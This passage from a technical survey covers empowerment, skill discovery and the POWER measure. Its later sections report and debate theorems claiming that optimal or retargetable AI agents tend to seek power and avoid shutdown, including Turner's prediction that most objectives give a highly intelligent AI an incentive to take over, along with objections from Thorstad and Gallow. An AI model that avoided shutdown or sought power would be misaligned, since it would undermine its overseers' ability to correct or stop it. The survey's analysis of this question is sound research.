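The resulting option, called an eigenoption, follows this reward until it can gain no more. For cells 1 to 5 of the corridor, the first vector has the values 0.98, 0.87, 0.64, 0.34 and 0, and the values in the other half mirror these with a minus sign. The option therefore goes to the left end, and reversing the sign gives one that goes to the right end. The next vector gives one option that goes to the centre and another that goes to the nearer end. The reward has the same form as METRA's and telescopes in the same way, but it uses a vector computed from the graph instead of a learned function.

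*Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time* (Jinnai, Park and colleagues, 2019) introduces covering options, which are meant to reduce the time a random walk needs to visit every state. The algorithm finds the first Laplacian vector, takes the two states with its highest and lowest values, creates options that lead from each to the other, adds the new connection to the graph, and repeats. In the corridor, the first pair of options joins cells 1 and 9 and turns the line into a ring. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue of $L$, a measure of how well connected the graph is, rises from 0.12 to 0.47. Starting from the centre, a random walk needs on average 80 steps to visit all nine cells on the line and 36 decisions on the ring, although each trip along the new connection takes eight moves.

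These methods need a graph small enough to analyse. An edge in the graph shows that a move is possible, but the agent may be unable to make it happen. In the random-transport world, every cell is a neighbour of every other, so the graph looks perfectly connected, but no option could take the agent to a chosen cell. Where moves are reliable, the choice between a central and a distant destination depends on the agent's purpose. Covering options take an exploring agent to distant states, whereas an agent waiting for a task may be better off in a bottleneck state, which Ji and colleagues connect with high potential empowerment.

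## Which states and skills the information objective singles out

Ji and colleagues reach their result about bottleneck states by representing each policy as a point whose coordinates are the shares of time the policy spends in each state. The shares add up to one, so with three states every policy lies in a triangle. Each corner stands for spending all the time in one state.

For example, in a corridor of three cells where moves never fail and $\gamma = 0.5$, an agent that starts in cell 2 has at least half of its occupancy there, because the first time step alone counts for half. If the agent stays, its occupancy of the three cells is (0, 1, 0). If it steps left and waits, the occupancy is (1/2, 1/2, 0), and if it steps right and waits, it is (0, 1/2, 1/2). These points are the corners of a smaller triangle, which contains the occupancy of every policy the agent could follow from cell 2.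 With more states, the reachable occupancies form a polytope, a solid with flat sides and corners called vertices.

The polytope has no dents or holes because an agent can mix policies. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, describe how one policy can combine two others, with occupancies $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, in the proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. In each state $s$ it follows the first policy with probability

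$$\lambda(s) = \frac{\lambda \rho_1(s)}{\lambda \rho_1(s) + (1-\lambda)\rho_2(s)}$$

and otherwise follows the second. Its occupancy then lies on the straight line between the two original points.

### Why the best skills are at the corners

If a reward depends only on the state, a policy's average reward is $\sum_s \rho(s)\,r(s)$. This is linear in the occupancy, so every such reward has a best policy at a vertex. Conversely, every vertex is best for some reward. A skill set with one policy for each vertex would therefore contain a best policy for any such task. From cell 2 of the short corridor, three skills are enough, although there are 27 ways to assign one action to each cell.

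Eysenbach and colleagues asked how close a skill set that maximises mutual information comes to this ideal. The mutual information is the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of each skill's occupancy from the average occupancy of all skills. The KL divergence of $p$ from $q$ is $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s) \log_2 \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$. It is infinite if some state has positive probability under $p$ but zero probability under $q$, and swapping $p$ and $q$ usually changes its value.

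To maximise the average divergence, the agent should use only vertices. A skill that goes left or right at random from cell 2 lies between two vertices. If the agent replaces it with the skills "left" and "right" and uses them equally often, the average occupancy stays the same, but the label now also reveals the direction.

All the skills in use must also have the same divergence from the average, since otherwise the agent could gain information by using the more distant ones more often. This explains the proportions in Ji and colleagues' counterexample, which has a reliable skill and a noisy one. If the agent uses both equally, the reliable skill is 0.415 bits from the average and the noisy one is 0.208 bits from it. If it uses the reliable skill three fifths of the time and the noisy one two fifths, which are the best proportions, both are 0.322 bits from the average.

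Requiring equal divergence limits the number of skills. With $|S|$ states, the average occupancy has $|S|-1$ free coordinates, and the common divergence brings the number of unknowns to $|S|$. Each skill adds an equation, so $|S|$ skills determine all the unknowns, and a further vertex could have the same divergence only by coincidence. Eysenbach and colleagues assume this coincidence does not occur and conclude that the agent learns at most $|S|$ distinct skills. Even without the assumption, $|S|$ skills are always enough to reach the maximum. A continuous label does not increase the number of skills needed, because many labels would then select the same few policies.

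### The policies it leaves out

An environment with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions can have up to $|A|^{|S|}$ vertices, but the information objective selects at most $|S|$ skills. For nine states and three actions, these limits are 19,683 vertices and nine skills. The objective can select fewer than $|S|$ skills, and in one three-state example in the 2021 paper it selects only two.

Suppose, for instance, that an agent has three actions, each of which leads to one of three final states with the following probabilities.

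| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If only the final state counts, the agent gets the most information by using A and B equally often. Both are then 0.447 bits from the average, while C is 0.064 bits away, so the agent never uses C. But C is a vertex, and if a later task rewards state 3, C is the best policy and succeeds twice as often as either learned skill.

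Eysenbach and colleagues therefore warn that simply picking the best learned skill will give poor results for many rewards. They also show that two natural changes fail to solve this. Measuring information about states and actions together raises the limit to $|S| \cdot |A|$ skills, but in an example with three states and four actions, the skills still covered only three of the six vertices. Training one policy for each combination of state and action missed the best policy for a reward that the agent could earn in either of two states. *Task Adaptation from Skills* (Yang et al., 2024) proposes an algorithm based on the Wasserstein distance that can in theory find every potentially optimal policy.

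These results concern exact maximisation in an environment with a finite number of states. If a robot's position is continuous, $|S|$ is infinite and the limit doesn't restrict the number of distinct skills. The analysis also treats each skill as a separate policy that can take any form. A neural network that shares its parameters between skills may not be able to represent some of the reachable occupancies, and Eysenbach and colleagues leave open whether practical algorithms learn so few distinct skills.

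### The average as a starting point

The paper's main theorem is more favourable to skill discovery, but it concerns the average of the skills. Suppose the agent chooses a starting occupancy $\rho$ before it knows its task. An adversary then chooses a reward $r$, and the agent changes its occupancy to $\rho'$. It pays for any reward it misses and for how far it has moved:

$$\min_{\rho}\,\max_{r}\,\min_{\rho'}\left[\max_{\rho^+} \mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho'}[r] + D_{\text{KL}}(\rho' \,\|\, \rho)\right]$$

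Here $\rho^+$ is the occupancy of an optimal policy for the reward, and the difference between the first two terms is the agent's regret. By the theorem, the whole expression equals the maximum of $I(S;Z)$, and the best starting point is the average occupancy of the skills that reach this maximum.

The agent can always switch to the optimal policy, which leaves it with no regret and a total loss of only $D_{\text{KL}}(\rho^+ \,\|\, \rho)$. If the adversary chooses the reward $r(s) = \log \rho^+(s) - \log \rho(s)$, this response has the lowest loss available to the agent. The worst-case loss is therefore the divergence between the starting point and the furthest reachable occupancy, and the agent should start where this divergence is smallest.

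In the three-cell corridor, the best starting point from cell 2 is (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), with a worst case of 0.585 bits. Starting from an even mixture of "left" and "right" gives a worst case of 1 bit, which is the divergence of "stay" from that mixture. Starting from "stay" gives an infinite worst case, because "stay" never visits the end cells.

The result does little to show that having separate skills is valuable. A single policy can have the average occupancy, so the agent could discard the skill labels and still have the best starting point, although its effective empowerment would be zero. The adaptation cost is also unrealistic because it assumes that the agent can search directly among occupancies, without collecting data or working out how to change its policy to produce the occupancy it wants. Eysenbach and colleagues show that this is equivalent to one step of an idealised learning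 algorithm and call it a strong assumption. Ji and colleagues drop this assumption in a separate bound for an agent that can only choose among its finished skills.

### Empowerment as a radius

The 2021 analysis fixes the distribution of starting states. Ji and colleagues instead consider a separate polytope $\mathcal{P}(s_0)$ for each starting state $s_0$, which lets them compare states as well as skills. Their Theorem 4.1 is

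$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0) = \min_{q}\,\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s_0)} D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Potential empowerment is the radius of the smallest KL ball that contains every occupancy $p$ the agent can reach from $s_0$. The ball's centre is the $q$ that minimises the largest divergence of any reachable $p$ from $q$, and the radius is that minimised divergence.

The proof rests on a standard theorem about channel capacity, and the argument behind it has two steps. Suppose a set of skills has the occupancies $p_z$ and the average occupancy $\bar p$. For any $q$,

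$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[D_{\text{KL}}(p_z \,\|\, q)\right] = I(Z;S_+) + D_{\text{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, q)$$

The last term is never negative, so the information is at most the average divergence of the skills from $q$, which is at most the divergence of the furthest reachable occupancy from $q$. This holds for every skill set and every $q$, so potential empowerment is at most the radius.

For the other direction, let $C$ be the information that the best skill set achieves and $q^*$ its average occupancy. Suppose some reachable occupancy $p$ diverged from $q^*$ by more than $C$. The agent could then add it as a new skill with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and its information would become approximately

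$$(1-\varepsilon)\,C + \varepsilon\, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q^*)$$

which is more than $C$. This is impossible if the skill set was already the best, so a ball of radius $C$ around $q^*$ contains the whole polytope. Since the divergences of the skills average $C$ and none exceeds it, every skill in use lies exactly on the surface of the ball.

For example, an agent in cell 2 of the short corridor with only the skills "left" and "right" has 0.5 bits of effective empowerment. "Stay" is 1 bit from the average of these two, which is more than 0.5 bits, so adding it must increase the agent's effective empowerment. The table gives the best skill sets for cell 2 and for an end cell.

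| Start | Skill | Occupancy of cells 1, 2 and 3 | Share of use | Bits from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 | go to cell 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/3 | 0.585 |
| Cell 2 | stay | 0, 1, 0 | 1/3 | 0.585 |
| Cell 2 | go to cell 3 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.585 |
| Cell 1 | stay | 1, 0, 0 | 11/21 | 0.392 |
| Cell 1 | go to cell 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 6/21 | 0.392 |
| Cell 1 | go to cell 3 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 4/21 | 0.392 |

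The agent can reach all three cells from either start, but from cell 1 it needs two steps to reach cell 3 and often stops before it arrives. The occupancies are therefore more alike, and the radius is smaller.

Noise shrinks the radius by making the occupancies more alike, just as it lowered empowerment on the slippery floor. A version of the theorem also holds for continuous state spaces, where the radius can be infinite.

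Ji and colleagues conclude that highly empowered states are central in information geometry. The centre $q^*$ is an occupancy, not a place. The theorem equates a state's empowerment with the size, or radius, of what the agent can reach from it, so a highly empowered state need not be in the middle of the map. An end cell of the corridor could easily have the largest radius if it had a lift to any of a hundred floors.

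### Empowerment as time saved

A second result, Lemma 4.2, expresses the same quantity in terms of hitting times. A rollout here means that the agent starts in $s_0$, follows one skill, and stops after each moment with probability $1-\gamma$. It then returns to $s_0$ and tries again. The hitting time $H(s_0 \to s_+)$ is the number of rollouts until one of them stops in the state $s_+$. The lemma compares an agent that draws a new skill for every rollout with one that commits to the skill $z$:

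$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0) = \max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{z,\,s_+}\left[\log_2 \mathbb{E}[H(s_0 \to s_+)] - \log_2 \mathbb{E}[H(s_0 \to s_+ \mid z)]\right]$$

The proof starts from the average number of rollouts the agent needs, which is $1/p$ if each rollout stops in $s_+$ with probability $p$. The difference between the two logarithms is therefore the logarithm of a ratio, the skill's probability of stopping in $s_+$ divided by the average of that probability over all skills. The average of this logarithm is the mutual information.

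From cell 2 of the short corridor, an agent that draws its skills at random stops in cell 3 in one sixth of its rollouts. If it always uses "go to cell 3", it stops there in half of them, a gain of $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. It stops in cell 2 in the other half, compared with two thirds under random skills, a loss of 0.42 bits. The gain and loss average to a net gain of 0.585 bits, as before.

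These hitting times count repeated rollouts from the same start rather than steps within one rollout. Distance affects them only because a rollout may stop before the agent arrives. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a skill that goes straight to a cell three steps away and waits there succeeds in one rollout out of eight on average.

Ji and colleagues titled the lemma "Bottleneck states are high potential empowerment states". They reason that an agent in a doorway between two rooms has to commit to different skills to reach different rooms quickly. If it chooses at random, many of its rollouts end in the wrong room, so commitment saves a lot of time. However, the equation holds for every starting state and contains nothing specific to bottlenecks, so the claim in the lemma's title depends on this interpretation and on the experiments.

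Whether a doorway has the highest empowerment also depends on the horizon. Suppose two rooms of 5 by 5 cells are joined by a doorway cell at one end of the wall between them. Within three steps, an agent can reach 21 cells from the centre of a room but only 13 from the doorway. Within six steps, it can reach 27 from the centre and 39 from the doorway. With reliable moves and a fixed horizon, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable cells, so the place with the highest empowerment changes from the centre to the doorway as the horizon grows.

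The researchers also studied a variant in which the agent draws a new skill after each stop and continues from where it is, instead of returning to the start. The first skill's influence on this longer journey then equals how much committing to that skill reduces temporal distance on average. Temporal distance here is a discounted measure of how many skills the agent runs before it arrives, whereas METRA uses the smallest number of steps. This discounted measure remains well defined in continuous spaces, where the chance of hitting one exact point is usually zero.

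### The room, the doorway and the key

Ji and colleagues tested these ideas in small grids where every move works as intended. A room of 25 cells with five actions can have up to $5^{25}$ vertices, about $3 \times 10^{17}$, so they used a sample. For each starting state, they drew 500 random rewards, computed the best occupancy for each with a standard solver, and used the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to find how often to use the resulting skills. The result is a lower bound on potential empowerment because the sample can miss useful vertices. They then trained a second policy with this estimate as its reward.

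In an open room of 5 by 5 cells, with $\gamma = 0.95$, empowerment was highest in the middle. The trained policy moved there, and the skills that started from the middle covered the whole room.

The doorway experiments used 8 by 8 grids divided by a wall with a single opening, either in the middle of the wall or in a corner. With $\gamma = 0.5$, where the agent stops after one step on average, the opening had high empowerment only if it was in the middle. If it was in a corner, the centres of the two halves had high empowerment instead. With $\gamma = 0.95$, or 19 steps on average, empowerment was high at the opening in both grids. The variant in which the agent continues from where it stopped produced similar maps.

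In the last experiment, walls formed a hallway in part of a 5 by 5 grid, and the agent could enter certain areas only while carrying a key. It could pick up the key or put it down at the top of the hallway. The researchers sampled 1,000 rewards per state and set $\gamma = 0.99$. Under the policy trained on empowerment, the agent started at the bottom without the key, walked past the centre to fetch it, and returned to the centre.

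The detour makes sense because the state includes both the agent's position and whether it has the key, so the same cell counts as two states with different empowerment. The agent can put the key down again, so it can reach every state whether or not it is holding the key, and holding it only saves time.

All three experiments fit the theory, but the grids are tiny and free of noise. The doorway maps also depend on room size, the opening's position and the horizon, so they don't establish that bottlenecks have the highest empowerment in general.

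### The earlier link to centrality

Researchers had noticed the connection with centrality long before there was a theorem. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *On Preferred States of Agents* (2008), compared empowerment with closeness centrality, a measure from graph theory. For a graph with $g$ nodes, the closeness of node $v$ is

$$C(v) = \frac{g-1}{\sum_{u \ne v} d(v,u)}$$

where $d(v,u)$ is the number of steps on the shortest path from $v$ to $u$. A node has a high closeness if the others are near it on average. Betweenness, which Şimşek and Barto used to choose options, instead counts the shortest paths that pass through a node.

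One of their two test environments was the grid with a pushable box that Klyubin and colleagues had used. They started the agent on top of the box and followed every possible sequence of 30 actions, which produced a graph of 419,121 states. They compared closeness with three-, five- and seven-step empowerment for states with the box in its original position. The two measures rose together wherever the box was within the agent's reach. Where the box was out of reach, empowerment was constant while closeness kept changing.

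The other environment was an artificial network of 400,000 nodes, a few of which have very many connections. Among the most central nodes, two-step and three-step empowerment correlated strongly with closeness. This correlation weakened at longer horizons because the agent could reach almost the whole network from any of these nodes. Anthony and colleagues suggested starting with the shortest horizon and lengthening it only if the agent sees no differences between states.

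The nine-cell corridor has the same problem with short horizons. Closeness falls from 0.40 in the centre to 0.33 in cell 3 and 0.22 at the ends, but two-step empowerment is 2.32 bits everywhere from cell 3 to cell 7. An agent in cell 3 that looks only two steps ahead has no reason to move to the centre. But it can compute its empowerment from nearby states alone, whereas computing closeness requires a map of the whole environment.

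Theorem 4.1 gives an exact expression for empowerment that also holds when moves are unreliable, a case the 2008 experiments left out. It does not prove that empowerment and closeness agree. In the random-transport world, every action leads to a random cell, so each cell is one step from every other and closeness has its highest possible value. But all policies have the same occupancy apart from the shared starting moment, so the polytope is a single point and its radius is zero.

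## POWER as the ability to achieve many possible goals

Empowerment depends on which futures an agent can reliably bring about, but not on their value. POWER instead averages how well the agent could do at many possible goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) bases this measure on a philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In this sense, money gives a person power because it helps with many goals, and physical restraint takes power away because it hinders most of them.

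### The definition, part by part

A goal here is a reward function $R$ that depends only on the state. The reward prior is the probability distribution over the reward functions that the agent may face. The POWER of a state $s$ is

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

The optimal value $V^*_R(s)$ is the largest expected discounted sum of rewards that any policy can achieve from $s$ under the reward function $R$, including the starting state's reward $R(s)$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over the reward prior. Because the maximum is taken separately for each $R$, the agent in effect learns its goal before it acts and can use a different policy for each goal.

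Turner and colleagues subtract $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it already is. Suppose every action from the start leads to an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. If every reward function in the prior gives 1 to the start and 0 to the absorbing state, the optimal value of the start is 1. But the agent's choices make no difference, and the POWER of the start is 0.

The remaining rewards have weights $\gamma, \gamma^2, \gamma^3$ and so on, which add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. This sum grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and the optimal value generally grows with it. The factor in front divides the total by this sum, which gives a weighted average of the rewards. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

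The formula can also be read in terms of the polytope of state occupancies. For every reward function, some optimal policy lies at a corner of this polytope. POWER is the average reward these optimal policies earn per time step, excluding the first.

### From the number of options to POWER

Suppose an agent can move from $s$ to any of $K$ absorbing states, and the reward of each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The best policy goes to the state with the highest reward and stays there, so POWER is the expected maximum of $K$ random numbers. All of them fall below $x$ with probability $x^K$, which gives

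$$\text{POWER}(s) = \int_0^1 (1 - x^K)\,dx = \frac{K}{K+1}$$

If all $K$ states are one step away, this holds for every $\gamma$. If some take longer to reach, rewards along the way also affect POWER, but their weight goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so POWER approaches the same value. The table compares this value with empowerment, which is $\log_2 K$ here if the horizon is long enough to reach every state.

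| Reachable absorbing states | POWER | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 3.32 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 6.64 |

Empowerment and POWER both rise with every added option. In this deterministic case, each determines the other, because an empowerment of $\mathcal{E}$ bits means $K = 2^{\mathcal{E}}$ options and therefore a POWER of $1/(1+2^{-\mathcal{E}})$. But doubling the number of options always adds one bit to empowerment, whereas it adds 0.167 to POWER when going from one option to two and only 0.005 when going from 100 to 200. An agent that can choose among 100 random rewards will almost always find a very good one, so another 100 hardly help.

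If the prior over rewards has a mean of 0.5, an agent with only one option has no empowerment, but its POWER is 0.5, the average reward of that option. A POWER of 0.5 under this prior therefore doesn't indicate control.

In the corridor without slips, the agent can reach and stay in all nine cells from anywhere, so POWER approaches 0.9 in every cell as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move reliably between two states in one step, in both directions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most $1-\gamma$. For a very far-sighted agent, reversible moves therefore hardly affect POWER, and the important moves are those it cannot undo.

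### Two rooms and an off state

Turner and colleagues illustrate their theorems with a graph of eight states. From the start, the agent can enter a left room, enter a right room, or move to an absorbing state that represents shutdown, called "off" here. It can't return to the start. Each room has an entry state and two inner states. In the right room, the agent can stay in either inner state, A or B, or switch between them. In the left room, it can stay in C, but from D it must go back to C on the next step.

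With independent uniform rewards, "off" has a POWER of 1/2 and A has a POWER of 2/3, since an agent in A can collect the better of two rewards for ever. For C the result is

$$\text{POWER}(C) = \frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3} + \frac{\gamma}{2}\right)$$

If C has the higher reward, the agent stays at C. If D has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step and gets C's reward in between. In either case, each pair of steps gives the agent the higher of the two rewards once, which averages 2/3, and C's reward once, which averages 1/2. POWER is therefore 0.611 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and falls towards 0.583 as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

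With $\gamma$ close to 1 and the same uniform reward distribution, going right is the best first move with probability 47%, going left with 29%, and switching off with 24%.

### What "most reward functions" means

These percentages depend on the reward prior. If the agent's only possible goal were to be off, the off state would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore exchanged the labels of states to get a comparison that holds for any prior.

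In their theorems, an option is a pattern of discounted visits to states that some policy can produce, rather than a skill. One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. In the example, swapping C with A and D with B turns "stay in C" into "stay in A", and "alternate between C and D" into "alternate between A and B". An agent in A can do both. It can also move to B and stay there, which has no counterpart in the left room. The options at A therefore contain a copy of those at C, but the reverse is false.

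"Most" refers to permutations, the different ways of assigning the same rewards to the states. If an agent does better from C than from A under some reward function, swapping the rewards of C and A, and those of D and B, produces a reward function under which it does better from A. Swapping them again restores the original, so two different reward functions never become the same one after the swap. Therefore, at least as many permutations favour A as favour C.

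The same argument applies to a reward prior, with permutations that reassign reward distributions among states. If the options at $s$ contain a copy of those at $s'$, then for every $\gamma$ and every prior with bounded rewards, at least as many permutations give $s$ strictly more POWER than $s'$ as the reverse. The copy can leave out options at $s'$ that are never the only best choice for any reward function, such as alternating between A and B.

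Suppose the rewards 0, 5, 6, 9 and 10 go to the five states A, B, C, D and "off" in some order, and $\gamma$ is so close to 1 that only the long run matters. Going right is best for 60 of the 120 possible assignments, going left for 30 and switching off for 30. With the rewards 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the counts are 48, 48 and 24. Going left is best more often here because a reward of 16 is worth having even on every other step. "Most" therefore includes a tie, and the theorem guarantees only that going right is best for at least as many assignments as going left.

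An action that leads to more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example with $\gamma = 1$ in which one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. Every long-run possibility available from the second state is also available from the first. But when rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, the move to the state with less POWER is optimal with probability 2/3, and the move to the state with more POWER is optimal with probability 1/3.

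The theorem about actions therefore has an additional condition. Suppose the options that begin with action $a$ contain a copy of those that begin with $a'$, and the agent can enter the regions these actions lead to only by taking one of the two actions. Then $a$ is optimal under at least as many permutations as $a'$, and in this sense keeping options open tends to be optimal. In the two-room example, going right satisfies the condition relative to going left.

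Exact copies are rare in larger environments, so Turner and colleagues prove another version for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. This version compares the long-run patterns an agent can end up in and ignores how it gets there. It implies that such an agent tends not to end up in any particular absorbing state if it could stay forever in at least two other states. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost enters a "game over" state, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of other long-run patterns. The theorem therefore implies that avoiding immediate death is optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's score. Irregular randomness in an environment can still make the theorem inapplicable by destroying the required symmetry.

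### POWER and empowerment compared

| | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | bits | average reward |
| Assumption about goals | none | a reward prior |
| Behaviour | the mix of behaviours that conveys the most information | the optimal policy for each reward function |
| What counts as the result | the state after $n$ steps or at a random stopping time | all later states, with weights set by $\gamma$ |
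| Value if the agent has no influence | 0 | the average reward it receives anyway |
| Effect of noise | different behaviours become harder to tell apart | high and low rewards average out |

Turner and colleagues consider POWER better suited than empowerment to Markov decision processes because it uses optimal values. They criticise $n$-step empowerment for its arbitrary horizon and give a graph in which the empowerment value keeps changing depending on whether $n$ is odd or even. This criticism does not directly apply to Ji and colleagues' definition, which replaces the fixed horizon with a random stopping time.

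Noise affects the two measures differently. Suppose, as before, that an agent can choose a target among 100 cells at every step and lands there with probability $c$, and in a random cell otherwise. It always aims for the cell with the highest reward, so if rewards are independent and uniform, its POWER is $c$ times the expected highest reward (0.990) plus $1-c$ times the average reward (0.5).

| Chance that the command works | POWER | Empowerment in bits |
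|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.745 | 2.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.941 | 5.52 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 6.64 |

POWER rises linearly with how often a command works, so a command that works half the time provides half of the possible gain in POWER but only 36% of the possible empowerment.

Noise can also lower POWER without affecting empowerment. If an agent has two moves and each leads reliably to its own absorbing state, it has 1 bit of empowerment and a POWER of 0.667. Now suppose each move leads at random to one of two absorbing states, with no overlap between the moves. Each final state still corresponds to only one move, so empowerment remains 1 bit. But the agent cannot choose between the two states behind each move, and its POWER falls to 0.617. Because of differences like this, the two measures can rank states differently.

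### The prior and the description of states

POWER depends on which goals one considers possible. Suppose the agent's goal is to be in one of 100 equally likely states, and it gets a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. An agent that can choose among $K$ of these states then has a POWER of $K/100$. Each option adds the same amount, whereas when rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, the second option adds far more than the hundredth. An agent with more options still has more POWER in both cases, but this may not hold if some states are more likely to be the goal than others.

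The theorems count permutations instead of assuming a prior, but this gives every permutation the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They argue that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Empowerment needs no reward prior, but it gives equal value to being able to choose each distinguishable outcome, which can be just as unrealistic for a given set of tasks.

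The result also depends on what counts as a separate state. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move through freely but never leave. These states could stand for harmless internal activities such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions. In the two-room example, a Dreamland of four connected states would have a POWER of 0.8, compared with 2/3 for the right room.

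Thorstad sees a dilemma here. If agents would go to Dreamland, designers could keep them harmless by offering them one. If a sophisticated agent would instead recognise that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly, then counting states is also a poor way to predict whether it would avoid an ordinary off state.

One solution for POWER is a prior that gives similar states similar rewards. If the four dream states always had the same reward, their POWER would return to 0.5. Such a prior does not fix the count of permutations, which gives equal weight to reward functions that treat the dream states as completely different. Dividing a state into several also raises empowerment, as long as the agent can choose among them and its sensors can tell them apart.

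### Optimal agents and trained agents

Turner and colleagues assume optimal policies, but they point out that learned policies are rarely optimal and that real agents usually cannot observe the whole state. They say that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. They also define a version of POWER for agents that cannot find the best policy, which better fits an agent with a limited set of skills.

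Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption of optimality. They consider decision procedures ranging from optimal to random, including some that learn from experience, and find that many are "retargetable". Roughly, this means that changing a parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect the procedure from one set of outcomes to another. They show that retargetability is enough to produce a tendency to seek power.

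For example, suppose an agent chooses among "off" and two other final states, only one of which has a reward. The agent picks the rewarded state 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. This is far from optimal, but the agent still stays on 80% of the time if the reward is in either of the states other than "off". Two of the three possible reward functions therefore make it more likely to stay on than to switch off. An agent that switched off whatever its reward function would not be retargetable and would not tend to stay on.

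In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner adds that useful training processes are often retargetable, and that a larger share of parameter settings leads to power-seeking when more power is at stake. He also draws stronger conclusions than the original paper, predicting that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) also addresses trained agents, and Thorstad lists it among the theorems that build on Turner and colleagues' model.

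Turner later became more critical of his own theorems. He wrote that the original paper strongly makes the mistake of treating reward as what a trained agent tries to obtain. Reward determines which behaviour training reinforces, but the resulting agent need not pursue reward. He also called the focus on optimal policies a red herring for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. In his view, the paper on retargetable decision-makers makes the mistake about reward less strongly and is more likely to apply to realistic agents.

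### Whether the theorems predict behaviour

For a robot that learns skills before it has a task, the reward prior can represent the tasks that people may later give it. POWER then measures how well prepared the robot is for those tasks, without any claim about the robot's own goals. Most of the dispute over the theorems concerns a different use, predicting what an AI system with unknown goals will do.

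In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects to inferring what an agent will pursue from what it would find useful. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Whether an agent will seek power depends on what it would have to give up, what it would risk and what else it could do.

To test the idea more directly, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with randomly drawn desires. In a one-off decision between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more actions, if the strength of her desire for each outcome follows the same normal distribution, she is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. The values of an uncertain action's possible outcomes tend to average out, so that action is less likely to be the best. The same averaging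 explains why noise lowers POWER.

Sia, the agent in Gallow's model, tends to prefer options that leave her more choices later when she makes a series of decisions. In one example, she can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If there are ten prizes and she cares only about which one she gets, today's prize has a 10% chance of being the best, so there is a 90% chance that she waits. Gallow thus confirms the basic mechanism behind POWER with a different model.

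He doubts that the mechanism leads to the behaviour people worry about. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more later choices, so random desires make her much more likely to play. A preference for more choices is therefore not the same as a preference for survival. It also doesn't clearly make Sia want to eliminate people, since a world without them might give her fewer choices.

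POWER is the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and an agent could seek it to save the whales. Thorstad (2024) argued that the leading power-seeking theorems face five challenges, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. In a 2026 paper, he objects that the claim that agents will avoid shutdown is much weaker than the claim that they will seek enough power to disempower humanity.

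Thorstad also argues that facts about permuted goals provide little evidence about an agent's actual goals. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the two values were swapped. Adding blackmail and murder as options produces many more permutations that favour a crime, but it hardly makes this person more likely to commit one. The person's values came from upbringing and moral learning, not random assignment, and Thorstad expects the training of a capable AI system to be similarly selective.

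Turner and colleagues' argument is strongest when nobody knows which goals training will produce. In that case, they write, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking if the conditions of the theorems hold. Thorstad responds that language models already show considerable moral understanding. When he asked GPT-4o, an older model, whether it would give people tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Turner had already answered this kind of argument in his dissertation by pointing out that an AI system may know what people want without being motivated to do it. A model's reply to a hypothetical question is also weak evidence of how it would act. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how far training narrows the range of goals, which can't be determined from the theorems or the definition of POWER.

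## Whether more control in bits means better results on unknown goals

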